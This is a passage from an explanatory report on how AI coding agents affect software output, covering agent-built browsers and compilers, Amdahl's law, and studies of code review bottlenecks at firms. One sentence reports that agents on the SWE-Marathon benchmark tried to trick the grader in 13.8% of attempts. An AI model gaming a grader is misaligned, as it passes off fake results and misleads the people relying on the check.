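Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that the critic, embedding-shapes, then directed a single agent for three days to build a browser that could display ordinary web pages in 20,000 lines of code. Willison puts Cursor's browser at about 1.6 million lines, eighty times as many. Cursor's agents attempted more, including a JavaScript engine, so not all of the extra code is waste. But the line counts are a poor guide to how much more of the web the larger browser could display.

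### Anthropic's C compiler

Anthropic's agents had stricter checks when they built a C compiler in early 2026. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the company, describes the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026). Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 100,000 lines over nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and it passed about 99% of the tests in most standard suites.

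C compilers have decades of public tests, and Carlini could also check the new compiler against GCC, an established compiler that can build the same programs. When the agents got stuck on Linux, Carlini had GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler the rest. If the result failed, the fault was probably in the files the new compiler had handled, and the agents could narrow it down without a person's help.

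The compiler still had large gaps. It relied on GCC for a piece of code that starts Linux on Intel-type processors, and its own tools for the last steps of building a program were unreliable. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all its optimisations switched off. New features and fixes often broke things that had worked. Soon after the release, a user reported that it could not compile "hello world", the short program beginners write first, because it did not find some standard files on that user's machine. Carlini had already warned that the compiler could not yet replace a real one.

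### Where a cheap and complete check exists

For some tasks, the check covers everything that matters. Hobbyists rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, which used to take volunteer teams years. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (404 Media, 2026) reports that by October 2026 they were doing much of this work with AI. The operators of decomp.dev, the site where the community gathered, closed it because they thought AI had broken the social side of the hobby.

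TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that decompiling games suits agents because a computer can automatically compare the result with the original. In the strictest version, hobbyists compile the rebuilt code and compare the output with the original program byte by byte. If every byte matches, the rebuilt game will behave like the original even in situations that nobody thought to test. An agent can try thousands of times before a person has to look at anything. The matching code may still be hard to read, because functions with meaningless names can produce the same bytes. The hobbyists also don't have to work out what players want, because the studio decided that when it made the game.

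Most new software has no existing program to be checked against. Detailed public standards for browsers and reference pictures of web pages helped Cursor's agents, but covered only part of what a browser must do. Agents can also exploit an incomplete check. Bhati cites SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long programming tasks, on which agents in 13.8% of attempts tried to trick the grader instead of doing the work. Where the check can't tell a real solution from a false one, more attempts don't help, and a person has to judge the result.

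Mathematicians can check a proof completely by writing it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, as Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months, but Lean's community certified it the next day. People had to confirm that the Lean code stated the right theorem, and computers could check the rest.

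Five days after the release, a version with 76,000 lines appeared. Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also confirmed this version with computer checks. By line count, the original contains more than 220 times as much mathematics, but both versions prove the same hypothesis.

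## Why a large gain in writing code becomes a small gain in releases

Even when AI writes code that is good enough to keep, the time spent on the other stages limits how much a team gains. If writing code takes 30% of the time for each feature, making it instant leaves the other 70%, so the team can finish at most 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43, times as many features.

Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who presented it in 1967. If one stage takes a share p of the total time and becomes k times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ k) times as fast. If writing code takes 30% of a team's time, doubling the speed of writing makes the team 1.18 times as fast. Writing code ten times as fast makes the team 1.37 times as fast, and a further thousandfold improvement would raise that only to 1.43.

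The law assumes that the team spends all the time it saves on the other stages. At the garden shop, Ana can't spend her spare hours approving her own pull requests, so the shop would lose some of the saving. The law also assumes that each feature involves as much work as before. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people usually give a more powerful computer larger problems. A team that writes code faster may likewise build larger features instead of more of them. The formula alone therefore isn't enough to predict how much extra software a team will finish.

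### How the GitHub study compared developers

Demirer and colleagues measured six kinds of output from more than 100,000 developers before and after they started using AI: lines changed, files touched, commits, pull requests, repositories contributed to, and releases. The developers adopted their tools in 2022 or 2025, and the data end in early 2026, so the results do not cover the stronger agents that came out later that year.

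The researchers first had to find out when each developer started using each kind of AI tool. For autocomplete, they used Microsoft's records of GitHub Copilot subscriptions from 2022, when autocomplete was the only AI tool a subscription included. Microsoft's records also showed when a developer first used Copilot's interactive agent. For Claude Code, the researchers used the date a developer first committed a CLAUDE.md file, which the tool reads for instructions at the start of a conversation. Autonomous agents open pull requests under a recognisable account or branch name, so the researchers used the date of the first such pull request.

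Developers who start using an autonomous agent also use interactive agents about five times as much as before. The researchers therefore credited the work in the autonomous agent's own pull requests to that agent, and any increase in these developers' other output to interactive agents.

People often try a new tool just as they begin a busy stretch of work, so a before-and-after comparison would be misleading. The researchers instead matched each adopter with a developer who had never visibly adopted any of the tools and who was active one year before the adopter's first use. If Ana first used Claude Code on June 10, 2025, her match had to have opened a pull request on June 10, 2024. They chose the candidate whose number of commits over the previous eleven weeks was closest to hers.

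They went back a year because a developer who seemed to be working without AI in 2025 might have been using it privately. Developers who did avoid it might also have been less active in general. But any other difference between 2024 and 2025 can affect the estimate, including other AI tools that adopters took up later.

The researchers then compared each person's output with their own earlier average. Suppose Ana goes from 3 commits a week to 7, up 133%, while her match goes from 3 to 3.3, up 10%. The estimated effect for this pair is the difference, 123 percentage points. The main results average these differences over weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because people experiment more in the first weeks. In the first week with an interactive agent, commits were 259% above normal.

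The researchers used two tools without AI as placebos. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra collaboration features. Docker packs programs into containers, and its adoption, like Claude Code's, can be detected by a new file with a particular name. If output also rose after developers adopted these tools, part of the apparent AI effect might come from the timing of adoption. Docker may itself make developers more productive, so the researchers treat its effect as an upper limit on this bias.

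### What happened at each stage

The table gives the percentage increase in a developer's weekly output. The sums come from the unrounded figures.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three added together | Docker (no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% | 183% |
| Files touched | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% | 68% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% | 23% |
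| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% | 22% |
| Repositories | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% | 12% |

Developers who started using interactive agents changed more than eight times as many lines as before. They made about twice as many commits, opened 65% more pull requests and contributed to 26% more repositories. Releases rose by 20%. With autonomous agents, pull requests rose more than commits, probably because these agents open pull requests themselves.

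The best-known figures from Demirer and colleagues are 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The researchers got these figures by adding the effects of three generations of tools and rounding the totals. They measured the effect of autocomplete on people who adopted it in 2022 and the effect of agents on people who adopted them in 2025, but did not follow anyone through all three generations. "Projects" are the repositories a developer committed to in a given week, which need not be new or finished.

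The release figure is a weekly count of the repositories that put out at least one release, among all those a developer had committed to over the previous twelve weeks. A release that a colleague prepared counts, but a second release from the same repository in the same week does not. Projects that deploy every change straight to their servers may never publish a release on GitHub. Someone who contributes to more repositories will also tend to have a higher count, even if no single project ships more often. Since repositories rose by 26% and releases by 20%, this could account for much of the gain. On the other hand, each release may contain more than it used to, as Gustafson's objection would suggest, and the figure doesn't measure that.

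Some of the drop from commits to releases may come from a change in who is in the sample. A percentage change needs a starting number above zero, so the release figure excludes developers whose repositories had no release in the eleven weeks before adoption. For interactive agents, that left about 14,000 of the 121,000 adoptions used for the commit figure. (A developer who adopted two tools counts twice.) The remaining developers are probably more active than average, and active developers gained less on every measure. The release figure also leaves out anyone who released a first program with an agent's help, although this is one of the things AI might be best at.

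The gains varied greatly with how active people had been before adopting interactive agents. The researchers divided adopters into ten equal groups, separately for each kind of output, by how much of it they had previously produced. Lines changed rose by 13,109% in the least active group. In the most active groups, lines fell by 3%, commits rose by 12% and releases did not increase. In the third most active groups, lines rose by 52%, commits by 36% and releases by 17%, so the gain shrank much less between lines and releases than in the overall averages. Much of the overall drop from 741% for lines to 20% for releases therefore comes from people who had written little code before. Without the most and least active groups, the average gain is still 459% for lines and 28% for releases.

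The averages also overstate the growth in total output because they give every developer's percentage equal weight. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%.

The 20% gain in releases averages substantial gains for some tools with gains near zero for others. It was 29% for Claude Code but 1% for Copilot's interactive agent. Among people who had adopted an autonomous agent, the gain the researchers credited to interactive use was 38% for GitHub's agent and zero for OpenAI's Codex. These differences may come from the tools or from the people who chose them, and the estimates for single tools have wide margins of error. Yet lines of code rose by more than 450% for every one of these tools.

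Better models seem to increase the gain in coding. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits stabilized over the summer of 2025 and rose sharply after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Demirer and colleagues think better models explain this rise more than practice does. In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer says developers report doing "in a matter of minutes what used to take an entire day".

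### Busy periods, wordy code and private projects

The placebos help show how much of this comes from people adopting tools at busy times. GitHub Pro had no clear lasting effect on commits, but Docker adopters still made 23% more commits after 21 to 30 weeks. Even if all of Docker's effect were bias, subtracting it would leave interactive agents with 86% more commits, 43% more pull requests and 8% more releases. This correction would strengthen the contrast between code and releases, because the gain in coding would still be large while the gain in releases would be small enough that it could be due to chance.

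The comparison with Docker gives weaker support to the autocomplete results. Autocomplete's adopters changed 228% more lines and had 10% more releases, while Docker's adopters changed 183% more lines and had 12% more releases. Docker also had the larger effect on files and pull requests. Autocomplete probably helps people write code, since earlier field experiments found a productivity gain of roughly 26%. But the gain can evidently shrink sharply between lines and releases without any AI, so the drop for autocomplete is weak evidence about how AI affects the later stages.

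AI tools also tend to write wordy code, which could increase the number of lines and perhaps files without any extra useful work. This cannot explain the whole pattern, because longer code does not increase the number of commits or pull requests. For interactive agents, the gain still falls from 109% for commits to 20% for releases.

Developers might also split the same work into more commits, which would exaggerate that second drop. Demirer and colleagues found that lines per commit did not fall after adoption, although they should have if developers were simply committing smaller pieces. Some splitting could still be hidden if the code became wordier, because a smaller piece of work might then take just as many lines.

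Finally, the study covers only public repositories. According to GitHub's internal records for November 2025, about 24% of the people who used its autonomous agent used it in public repositories, and about 73% of their use was public. The rest used it only in private repositories. The estimates thus cover most of what the first group did with the agent, but they may not apply to company code. Companies may gain less from faster coding if their releases require several approvals, or more if their deployment is fully automated.

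### A formula for the shrinking gain

Amdahl's law divides total time into shares. Demirer and colleagues instead describe a chain whose stages are the six kinds of output in the table, from lines to releases. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with the effort people put in at that stage. For example, a release needs finished changes, but it also needs the garden shop's product manager to decide what to include and someone to write the help page.

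Two numbers describe how a stage works. The first, θ (theta), measures how strongly the stage's output depends on what it receives. If θ is 0.75, 1% more input produces about 0.75% more output. The second, σ (sigma), is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Plenty of code can make up for a shortage of human effort when σ is above 1, but not when it is below 1, in which case economists call the two inputs complements. When σ is zero, the inputs combine only in fixed proportions. For example, a factory with a hundred bicycle frames can make only a hundred bicycles, however many wheels it has.

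Suppose the output of one stage becomes G(s−1) times as large and people put in the same effort as before at every later stage. The output of the next stage then becomes G(s) times as large, where

G(s) = [θ × G(s−1)^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ) and ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

The formula gives the *pass-through*, the part of a gain at one stage that carries over to the next. Demirer and colleagues fitted θ and σ to the results for autocomplete. They chose autocomplete because it helps only with writing lines, so any gain at a later stage must have passed through the stages before it. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which gives ρ = −3.

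The following calculation is worked from the paper's formula and the measured effect of autocomplete on lines.

1. Lines rose by 228%, so G starts at 3.28. Raising 3.28 to the power −3 gives 1 ÷ 35.3, or 0.028.
2. The bracket becomes 0.75 × 0.028 + 0.25, or 0.271.
3. Raising 0.271 to the power −1/3 means taking the cube root of 1 ÷ 0.271, which is about 1.54. The formula therefore gives a 54% gain in files.
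4. Starting again with 1.54 in place of 3.28 gives 1.30 for commits. Further rounds give 1.19 for pull requests, 1.13 for repositories and 1.09 for releases.

With unlimited code, G starts at infinity and the first term in the bracket becomes zero, leaving 0.25. Files would then rise by a factor of about 1.59, the cube root of 4. The calculation for the later stages is unchanged.

| Output | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, from the formula | Unlimited code, from the formula | Interactive agents, measured |
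|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 228% (starting point) | unlimited | 741% |
| Files touched | 51% | 54% | 59% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 32% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 20% | 65% |
| Repositories | 14% | 13% | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 9% | 20% |

Under these assumptions, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. The calculated gain with autocomplete is already almost that large, and going from three times as much code to an infinite amount adds less than half a percentage point. This is because human effort has become the scarce input at every later stage, and more code doesn't increase it.

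The exact ceiling is less certain than the general idea. The formula gives nearly twice the measured gain in pull requests. It also applies the same two constants to all five stages, although writing code has little in common with deciding that a version is ready. Demirer and colleagues describe the model as highly stylised and its results as suggestive.

The low value of σ depends heavily on the steep drop between lines and files. If σ were 1 and θ stayed the same, the formula would give 144% more files, compared with the measured 51%. But lines are the least reliable of the six measures, and Docker adopters show a similar drop, from 183% to 68%. Any σ below 1 implies a ceiling on releases, but the height of that ceiling is uncertain because it is sensitive to σ. With σ at 0.5, for example, unlimited code would raise releases by 31%.

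### Why interactive agents exceed the ceiling

Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, about twice the maximum the formula gives for unlimited code. That maximum applies only to a tool that just writes lines of code. Interactive agents can also edit several files at once, summarise changes and point out what a reviewer should look at, so they also help at later stages. The measured gains in files, commits and pull requests are all about three times what the formula gives for a tool that only writes lines.

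Starting the formula at a later stage gives a rough test of this explanation. Starting from the measured 65% gain in pull requests, the formula gives 34% more repositories and 21% more releases. The measured gains were 26% and 20%, so the formula is too high for repositories but almost exactly right for releases. This fits the idea that interactive agents help up to the pull request and that people do the rest much as before. However, the constants are so rough that one close match could be luck.

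A tool that helps at a later stage can also raise releases more, because its gain passes through fewer stages. With the same constants, an unlimited supply of pull requests would raise releases by 32%, compared with about 9% for an unlimited supply of lines of code. A modest improvement in preparing releases could therefore increase releases more than a huge improvement in writing code.

The 20% may have another explanation. The formula keeps human effort fixed at every stage, but people can change how they spend their time. If an agent writes the refund button, Ana can spend the afternoon testing it or writing the help page that held up version 4.12. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, models this kind of shift with a worker who has a fixed amount of time and spends more of it on the remaining tasks when a machine takes over one.

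Some of the additional releases may therefore come from people moving their time to later stages, and the GitHub data can't separate this from the agents' direct help. Autocomplete users could move their time too, so the fitted constants already include some of this effect. But interactive agents save far more time, so people may have moved more of it than the constants allow for. If they can keep moving time this way, the true ceiling is higher than the calculated one. Amdahl's law describes the extreme case in which people move every hour they save.

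### O-rings and weak links

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) describes production as a set of tasks in which a mistake in any one can ruin the result. The single server that Knight Capital's technician missed was an extreme case. The theory is named after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, according to the encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory*. In this model, the qualities of the tasks multiply. If each of ten tasks preserves 90% of a product's value, the finished product keeps only about 35%. Doing one task perfectly raises that to about 39%, because the other nine still cause losses.

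The economist Charles Jones applied a similar idea to whole economies in *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, published in revised form in 2011. When inputs are complements, a problem at any point in production can greatly reduce the final output. Demirer and colleagues apply this reasoning to the stages of making a single product.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) extends the argument to AI. Computers can carry out enormous calculations almost instantly, but people still have to decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test. Jones calculates that fully automating tasks that account for a share s of spending can multiply output by at most 1 ÷ (1 − s). This has the same form as the limit in Amdahl's law, so a share of 30% again gives a maximum of 1.43. Demirer and colleagues show that their ceiling for a single stage reduces to this formula when σ is 0.5. They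 estimate that σ is 0.25, which implies a lower ceiling for the same share.

This argument does not depend on AI being weak or ceasing to improve. Jones expects AI capabilities to keep growing very rapidly but to have only a modest effect on total economic growth in the medium term (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) simulates a whole economy automating as quickly as the computer industry has. Growth explodes in this simulation, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks that had depended on people.

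Many AI researchers and company leaders expect large effects much sooner than many economists do. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement to the weight economists give to weak links. The size of the effect depends on how many of the remaining tasks AI can take over, and how soon. In software, AI went from writing lines of code in 2022 to writing whole pull requests in 2025. Most teams still need someone to review those pull requests before merging them.

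## How code review limits what companies can absorb

Agents have made pull requests quick to produce, but people still need time to review them, so a company may finish only as much work as its reviewers can handle. Two large studies from 2026 measured what happened to companies in this position, and their results at first appear to disagree.

### What a reviewer does

A reviewer looks for defects that the tests miss, such as the double refund that Ben noticed.

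The reviewer also judges whether the change fits the rest of the program. Ben did this when he rejected the agent's duplicate of the payment code, and he might object to a setting that nobody wants to explain to customers.

People also learn code they didn't write by reviewing it. After reading Ana's pull request, Ben knows how refunds work, so he and Ana can both fix them if they break. If an agent writes the button and nobody reads the code closely, there may be nobody at the shop who can fix it.

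How much review a project needs depends on who relies on it. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) contrasts a solo developer who has no users with a team that maintains a ten-year-old application. If the solo developer merges a bad change, nobody else suffers, but the team could break something that customers use every day. The team's code also reflects ten years of decisions that an agent or a new employee may know nothing about.

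### Why more changes mean longer waits

Every pull request, however small, takes some of the reviewer's time. Ben has to stop his own work, read the description and remember how that part of the shop works, so twice as many pull requests take him about twice as long.

Larger changes take longer to review because there is more to read and because their parts can affect one another. A change to three files has three pairs of files that might conflict, while a change to six files has fifteen. A reviewer won't check every pair, but has to work out which ones matter.

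The wait for code review can grow much faster than the number of changes. Suppose Ben can review five pull requests a day, and they arrive at irregular times and need varying amounts of work. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from submission to approval is 1 ÷ (c − a) days, where c is the number he can review per day and a is the number that arrive per day. The average is one day with 4 arrivals a day, two days with 4.5, and ten days with 4.9.

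If five or more arrive every day, the queue keeps growing until Ben reads less carefully, colleagues help him, an automated reviewer takes some of the work, or the authors submit less.

### What happened at hundreds of companies

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed work from the first lines of code to the finished task. Their data come from Jellyfish, a company that makes software for managers to track their engineering teams' work. Jellyfish combines coding records from sites such as GitHub with task lists, calendars, staff information and records of AI use. The August 2026 version of the paper covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

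The researchers used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on firms adopting AI at different times. Suppose two firms decide to buy the same agent in January, but one firm's lawyers approve it in March and the other's in October. From March to October, the change in the slower firm's output provides an estimate of how the faster firm's output would have changed without the agent. As in the GitHub study, the estimated effect is the difference between the two changes.

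This comparison works only if the two firms would otherwise have developed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton argue that the time firms need for security checks, legal approval and trials is mostly unrelated to how fast they are growing. That is plausible, although a well-run firm might both approve tools faster and improve faster for other reasons.

In an earlier post for Jellyfish, Chen and Stratton counted a firm as having adopted AI assistants once it began using a business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor. The adoption date applies to the whole firm, so the average effect includes employees who never opened the tool and is smaller than the effect on heavy users.

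The paper uses "assistants" to mean tools that suggest code or answer questions in a chat. They raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the increase in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, and all three increases were statistically significant.

To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted resolved issues in Jira, a widely used task-management program. A team resolves an issue once its code is in production, so this measure covers review, merging and deployment. They also counted epics, projects or features made up of many issues. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted assistants or agents, but the increases were not statistically significant. For agents, the researchers could rule out an increase in output of more than 12%.

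Firms finished the same number of issues, and those issues do not appear to have become more ambitious. The researchers used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average predicted time did not change.

Press accounts in October 2026 repeated the August figures, but Chen and Stratton revised the paper on November 14. The new version covers 445 million work events at 655 firms up to August 2026, according to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). The table's August figures for review come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the paper.

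| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Time in review | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Resolved issues | small rise, not significant | +13.7%, borderline |

The claim that agents produce no significant rise in finished work was correct for the August version but is now out of date. The new estimate is a 13.7% rise, above the 12% that version ruled out. The reason for the increase is uncertain because agents improved during the five additional months, firms had more time to adapt to them, and the set of firms changed. The gap between code and finished work remains large, with resolved issues rising less than a third as much as lines of code.

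### Why firms did not simply finish the same work with fewer people

A firm could also use agents to produce the same amount of software with fewer employees. Its output would then stay flat even though each employee produced more. Chen and Stratton tested this in the August version with two measures of employment: the number of people who list the firm as their employer on LinkedIn and the number of engineers active in Jellyfish's records.

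Neither total employment nor engineering employment changed significantly after firms adopted agents. The study rules out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but its estimate for engineers is less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%. Some firms may therefore have cut a meaningful number of engineering jobs without the study detecting it.

The work changed more clearly than the number of workers. According to Woodruff, the November version estimates that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) reports on two surveys of professional engineers, conducted six months apart, with 95 people answering both. Participants reported spending less time on most tasks, and 82% said they spent less time writing code. Their attention moved from creating code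 to verifying it. These are self-reports, but they agree with the activity records.

Firms can't always move people into review when they need to. Woodruff reports that people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews in the November data. A new employee first has to learn the code, and the colleagues who could explain it are the ones with the longest review queues. One engineer Chen and Stratton interviewed worked on a project where only one senior colleague could approve changes. That colleague had time to look at the engineer's work about once a week, according to Pipeline Mag.

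Even the companies that make coding agents have this problem. Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code and tests rarely slows her team down any more, but that verification, review and security now do. O'Reilly's report on her talk also describes data from CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests. Across 28 million runs, activity was very high on branches but flat or falling on the main version of the code.

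### More drafts, or worse drafts?

Review could take longer because reviewers receive more pull requests or because each one needs more work. Chen and Stratton's model includes both effects by letting AI change how fast people produce drafts and how good those drafts are.

The August figures suggest that quality matters. Pipeline Mag reports that reviewers requested changes on about 13% of pull requests before firms adopted agents and about 25% afterwards. The average size of a pull request did not change significantly, so the increase was not merely the result of longer pull requests.

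To see how the two effects combine, suppose each pull request takes an hour to review, plus another hour if the reviewer sends it back and the author resubmits it.

1. Before the firm adopts agents, 100 pull requests arrive and 13 go back. The reviewers spend 113 hours on them.
2. With 23% more pull requests of the same quality, the reviewers spend 139 hours.
3. With 23% more pull requests and a quarter of them going back, they spend about 154 hours, 36% more than at the start.

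A firm that responds only by adding reviewers will need more of them than it would expect from the number of pull requests. According to the August paper, if the lower quality of the drafts causes the delay, relief "would require improvements in the technology itself".

More requests for changes could also mean that reviewers have become stricter. The engineer who waited a week for approval said the company began requiring senior staff to approve AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. Such a rule would lengthen reviews even if later drafts were better. This is one case from 21 interviews, and the paper has no data on how many firms have similar rules.

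Data on bugs do not settle whether drafts got worse. In the November version, the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly and may have fallen slightly. This could mean either that drafts got worse and reviewers caught the extra faults, or that drafts stayed the same and reviewers became somewhat more careful. Woodruff adds that bug reports are a poor substitute for outage records, which the paper lacks.

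The estimated increase in review time was larger in the November data than before, even though those data include several months of newer agents. Better models should help if quality is the main problem, and FrontierCode's results suggest that newer models meet maintainers' requirements more often than those of 2025. There may have been so many more drafts that the total review work still grew, even though the drafts were better.

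When Jellyfish described an early version of the study, it offered two other explanations for the small gain in finished work. Engineers may spend the time they save on more testing or on cleaning up old code, which may not appear in Jira as extra output. Companies may also keep agents away from their most valuable projects because they worry about mistakes. Both are possible, but neither explains why pull requests wait so much longer for approval.

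Chen and Stratton also used their model to simulate the next five years. If review improves only at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341.4%. These forecasts depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but the difference between them shows how much the eventual gain depends on review. The levelling off comes from the same mechanism as the ceiling that Demirer and colleagues calculated for releases.

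### A company that ordered twice as many pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers active in a given month opened an average of 21.2 pull requests per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The 246 developers active in both periods increased their output by slightly more, so new hires do not explain the rise.

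To find out how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after first using an AI tool. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and was higher the more AI-written code they had accumulated. The date of the order had only a small effect.

The researchers then compared AI users only with colleagues in the same month, which removes the effect of anything that changed across the whole company at once. Their main estimate, based on this comparison, is that AI users in April 2026 produced about 1.46 times as much as they would have without AI. This estimate is cautious because it leaves out any benefit that reached everyone together, such as automated reviewers or better models. The true effect on the company could therefore be anywhere from about 1.46 to 2.09 times.

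Even the lower figure is uncertain. Two other statistical methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate was not statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods attribute too much of the growth in early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to AI. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest users gained nothing, but developers chose how much to use AI, and productive people may simply use it more.

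Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests, although they have an incentive to do so when managers count them. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. Features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall, so developers were not inflating the count with routine updates. They worked somewhat more outside normal hours, but extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain.

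AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the only cause of the difference. Much of the software that companies depend on is old, so an average that includes many new repositories may overstate how much AI raises output on it.

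The company did not limit spending on AI tools. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold over the same months, so spending per pull request increased more than tenfold, to roughly $19. That is still small compared with an engineer's salary, but it excludes the company's spending on Cursor and the time people spent reviewing.

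### How the company got through the extra reviews

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, because more people contributed code and each contributed more. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled, and the company kept up by changing its standard for sufficient review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
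| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number that received a written comment from a person rose by about two thirds, and the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while silent approvals roughly doubled.

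Reviewers who approved changes without comment during these months probably had less time for each change or relied on the automated reviewer's comments. A silent approval can also mean that a reviewer read the change carefully and found nothing wrong, and Ben might reasonably approve a corrected spelling mistake without writing anything. But pull requests got larger over this period, which would normally have given reviewers more to comment on.

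The available measures of quality did not worsen much. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change.

These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but they are weak evidence about slower damage. A revert happens only after somebody notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best response. The data didn't cover outages or how hard the code was to maintain. The company also decided which pull requests to label as AI-written, and those may have been safer to begin with.

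AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, even compared with changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. He and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more effort on these changes, not that authors had to repair them more often. In Chen and Stratton's firms, by contrast, reviewers requested changes almost twice as often as before.

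### Why the two studies seem to disagree

He and colleagues studied a company that doubled its pull requests, and Chen and Stratton studied hundreds of firms that finished only slightly more work. The results are much closer when both studies use the same measure, the number of pull requests. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI raised that number by 46%, and Chen and Stratton's November estimate is 35.7%. The small gain that Chen and Stratton found is in resolved issues. He and colleagues had no data from the company's task list, so they could not measure whether it also finished twice as many tasks or far fewer than that.

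The two studies also looked at different kinds of firms. He et al. studied a company that was enthusiastic about AI, had many new repositories and let developers spend as much as they liked on tools. They describe their result as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average. Chen and Stratton averaged over hundreds of firms, including some that had bought agents many of their engineers hardly used.

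The two studies also cover different periods. Much of the growth at the company came in early 2026, and the data in Chen and Stratton's August version ended in March. Their November version added five months of data and found larger gains at every stage, which brings the two studies' results closer together.

The most important difference was probably how the companies handled review. Nearly 80% of Chen and Stratton's firms had used an AI review tool by March 2026, but these tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests, according to Pipeline Mag. At the company that ordered the doubling, the share reached 84%. Most of the firms still had people approve code and accepted longer waits. That one company avoided much of the wait by letting a third of its pull requests through without human review.

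Before reading the November paper, Woodruff wrote that most teams respond to more code by approving it without really reading it. Woodruff withdrew the claim after seeing that reviews at these firms had become slower and more thorough. Woodruff now expects managers to push for faster approvals, and warns that a chart of approval times doesn't show whether they fell because the changes became easier to understand or because people stopped reading them.

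A company that skips human review can merge more code, but it gains more usable software only if the automated reviewer catches the problems people would have caught. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes can be merged without human review, and to set targets for how much human review the rest receive. For instance, a company could let an automated reviewer approve spelling corrections but require a person to review any change to code that moves customers' money.

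### Maintainers who did not order the code

The companies in both studies chose to adopt AI and could decide how much code to ask it for. Open-source maintainers have less control because anyone can propose changes to their projects' code. Some of these projects report a rise in poor AI-generated submissions that take up their core developers' time, according to Scientific American.

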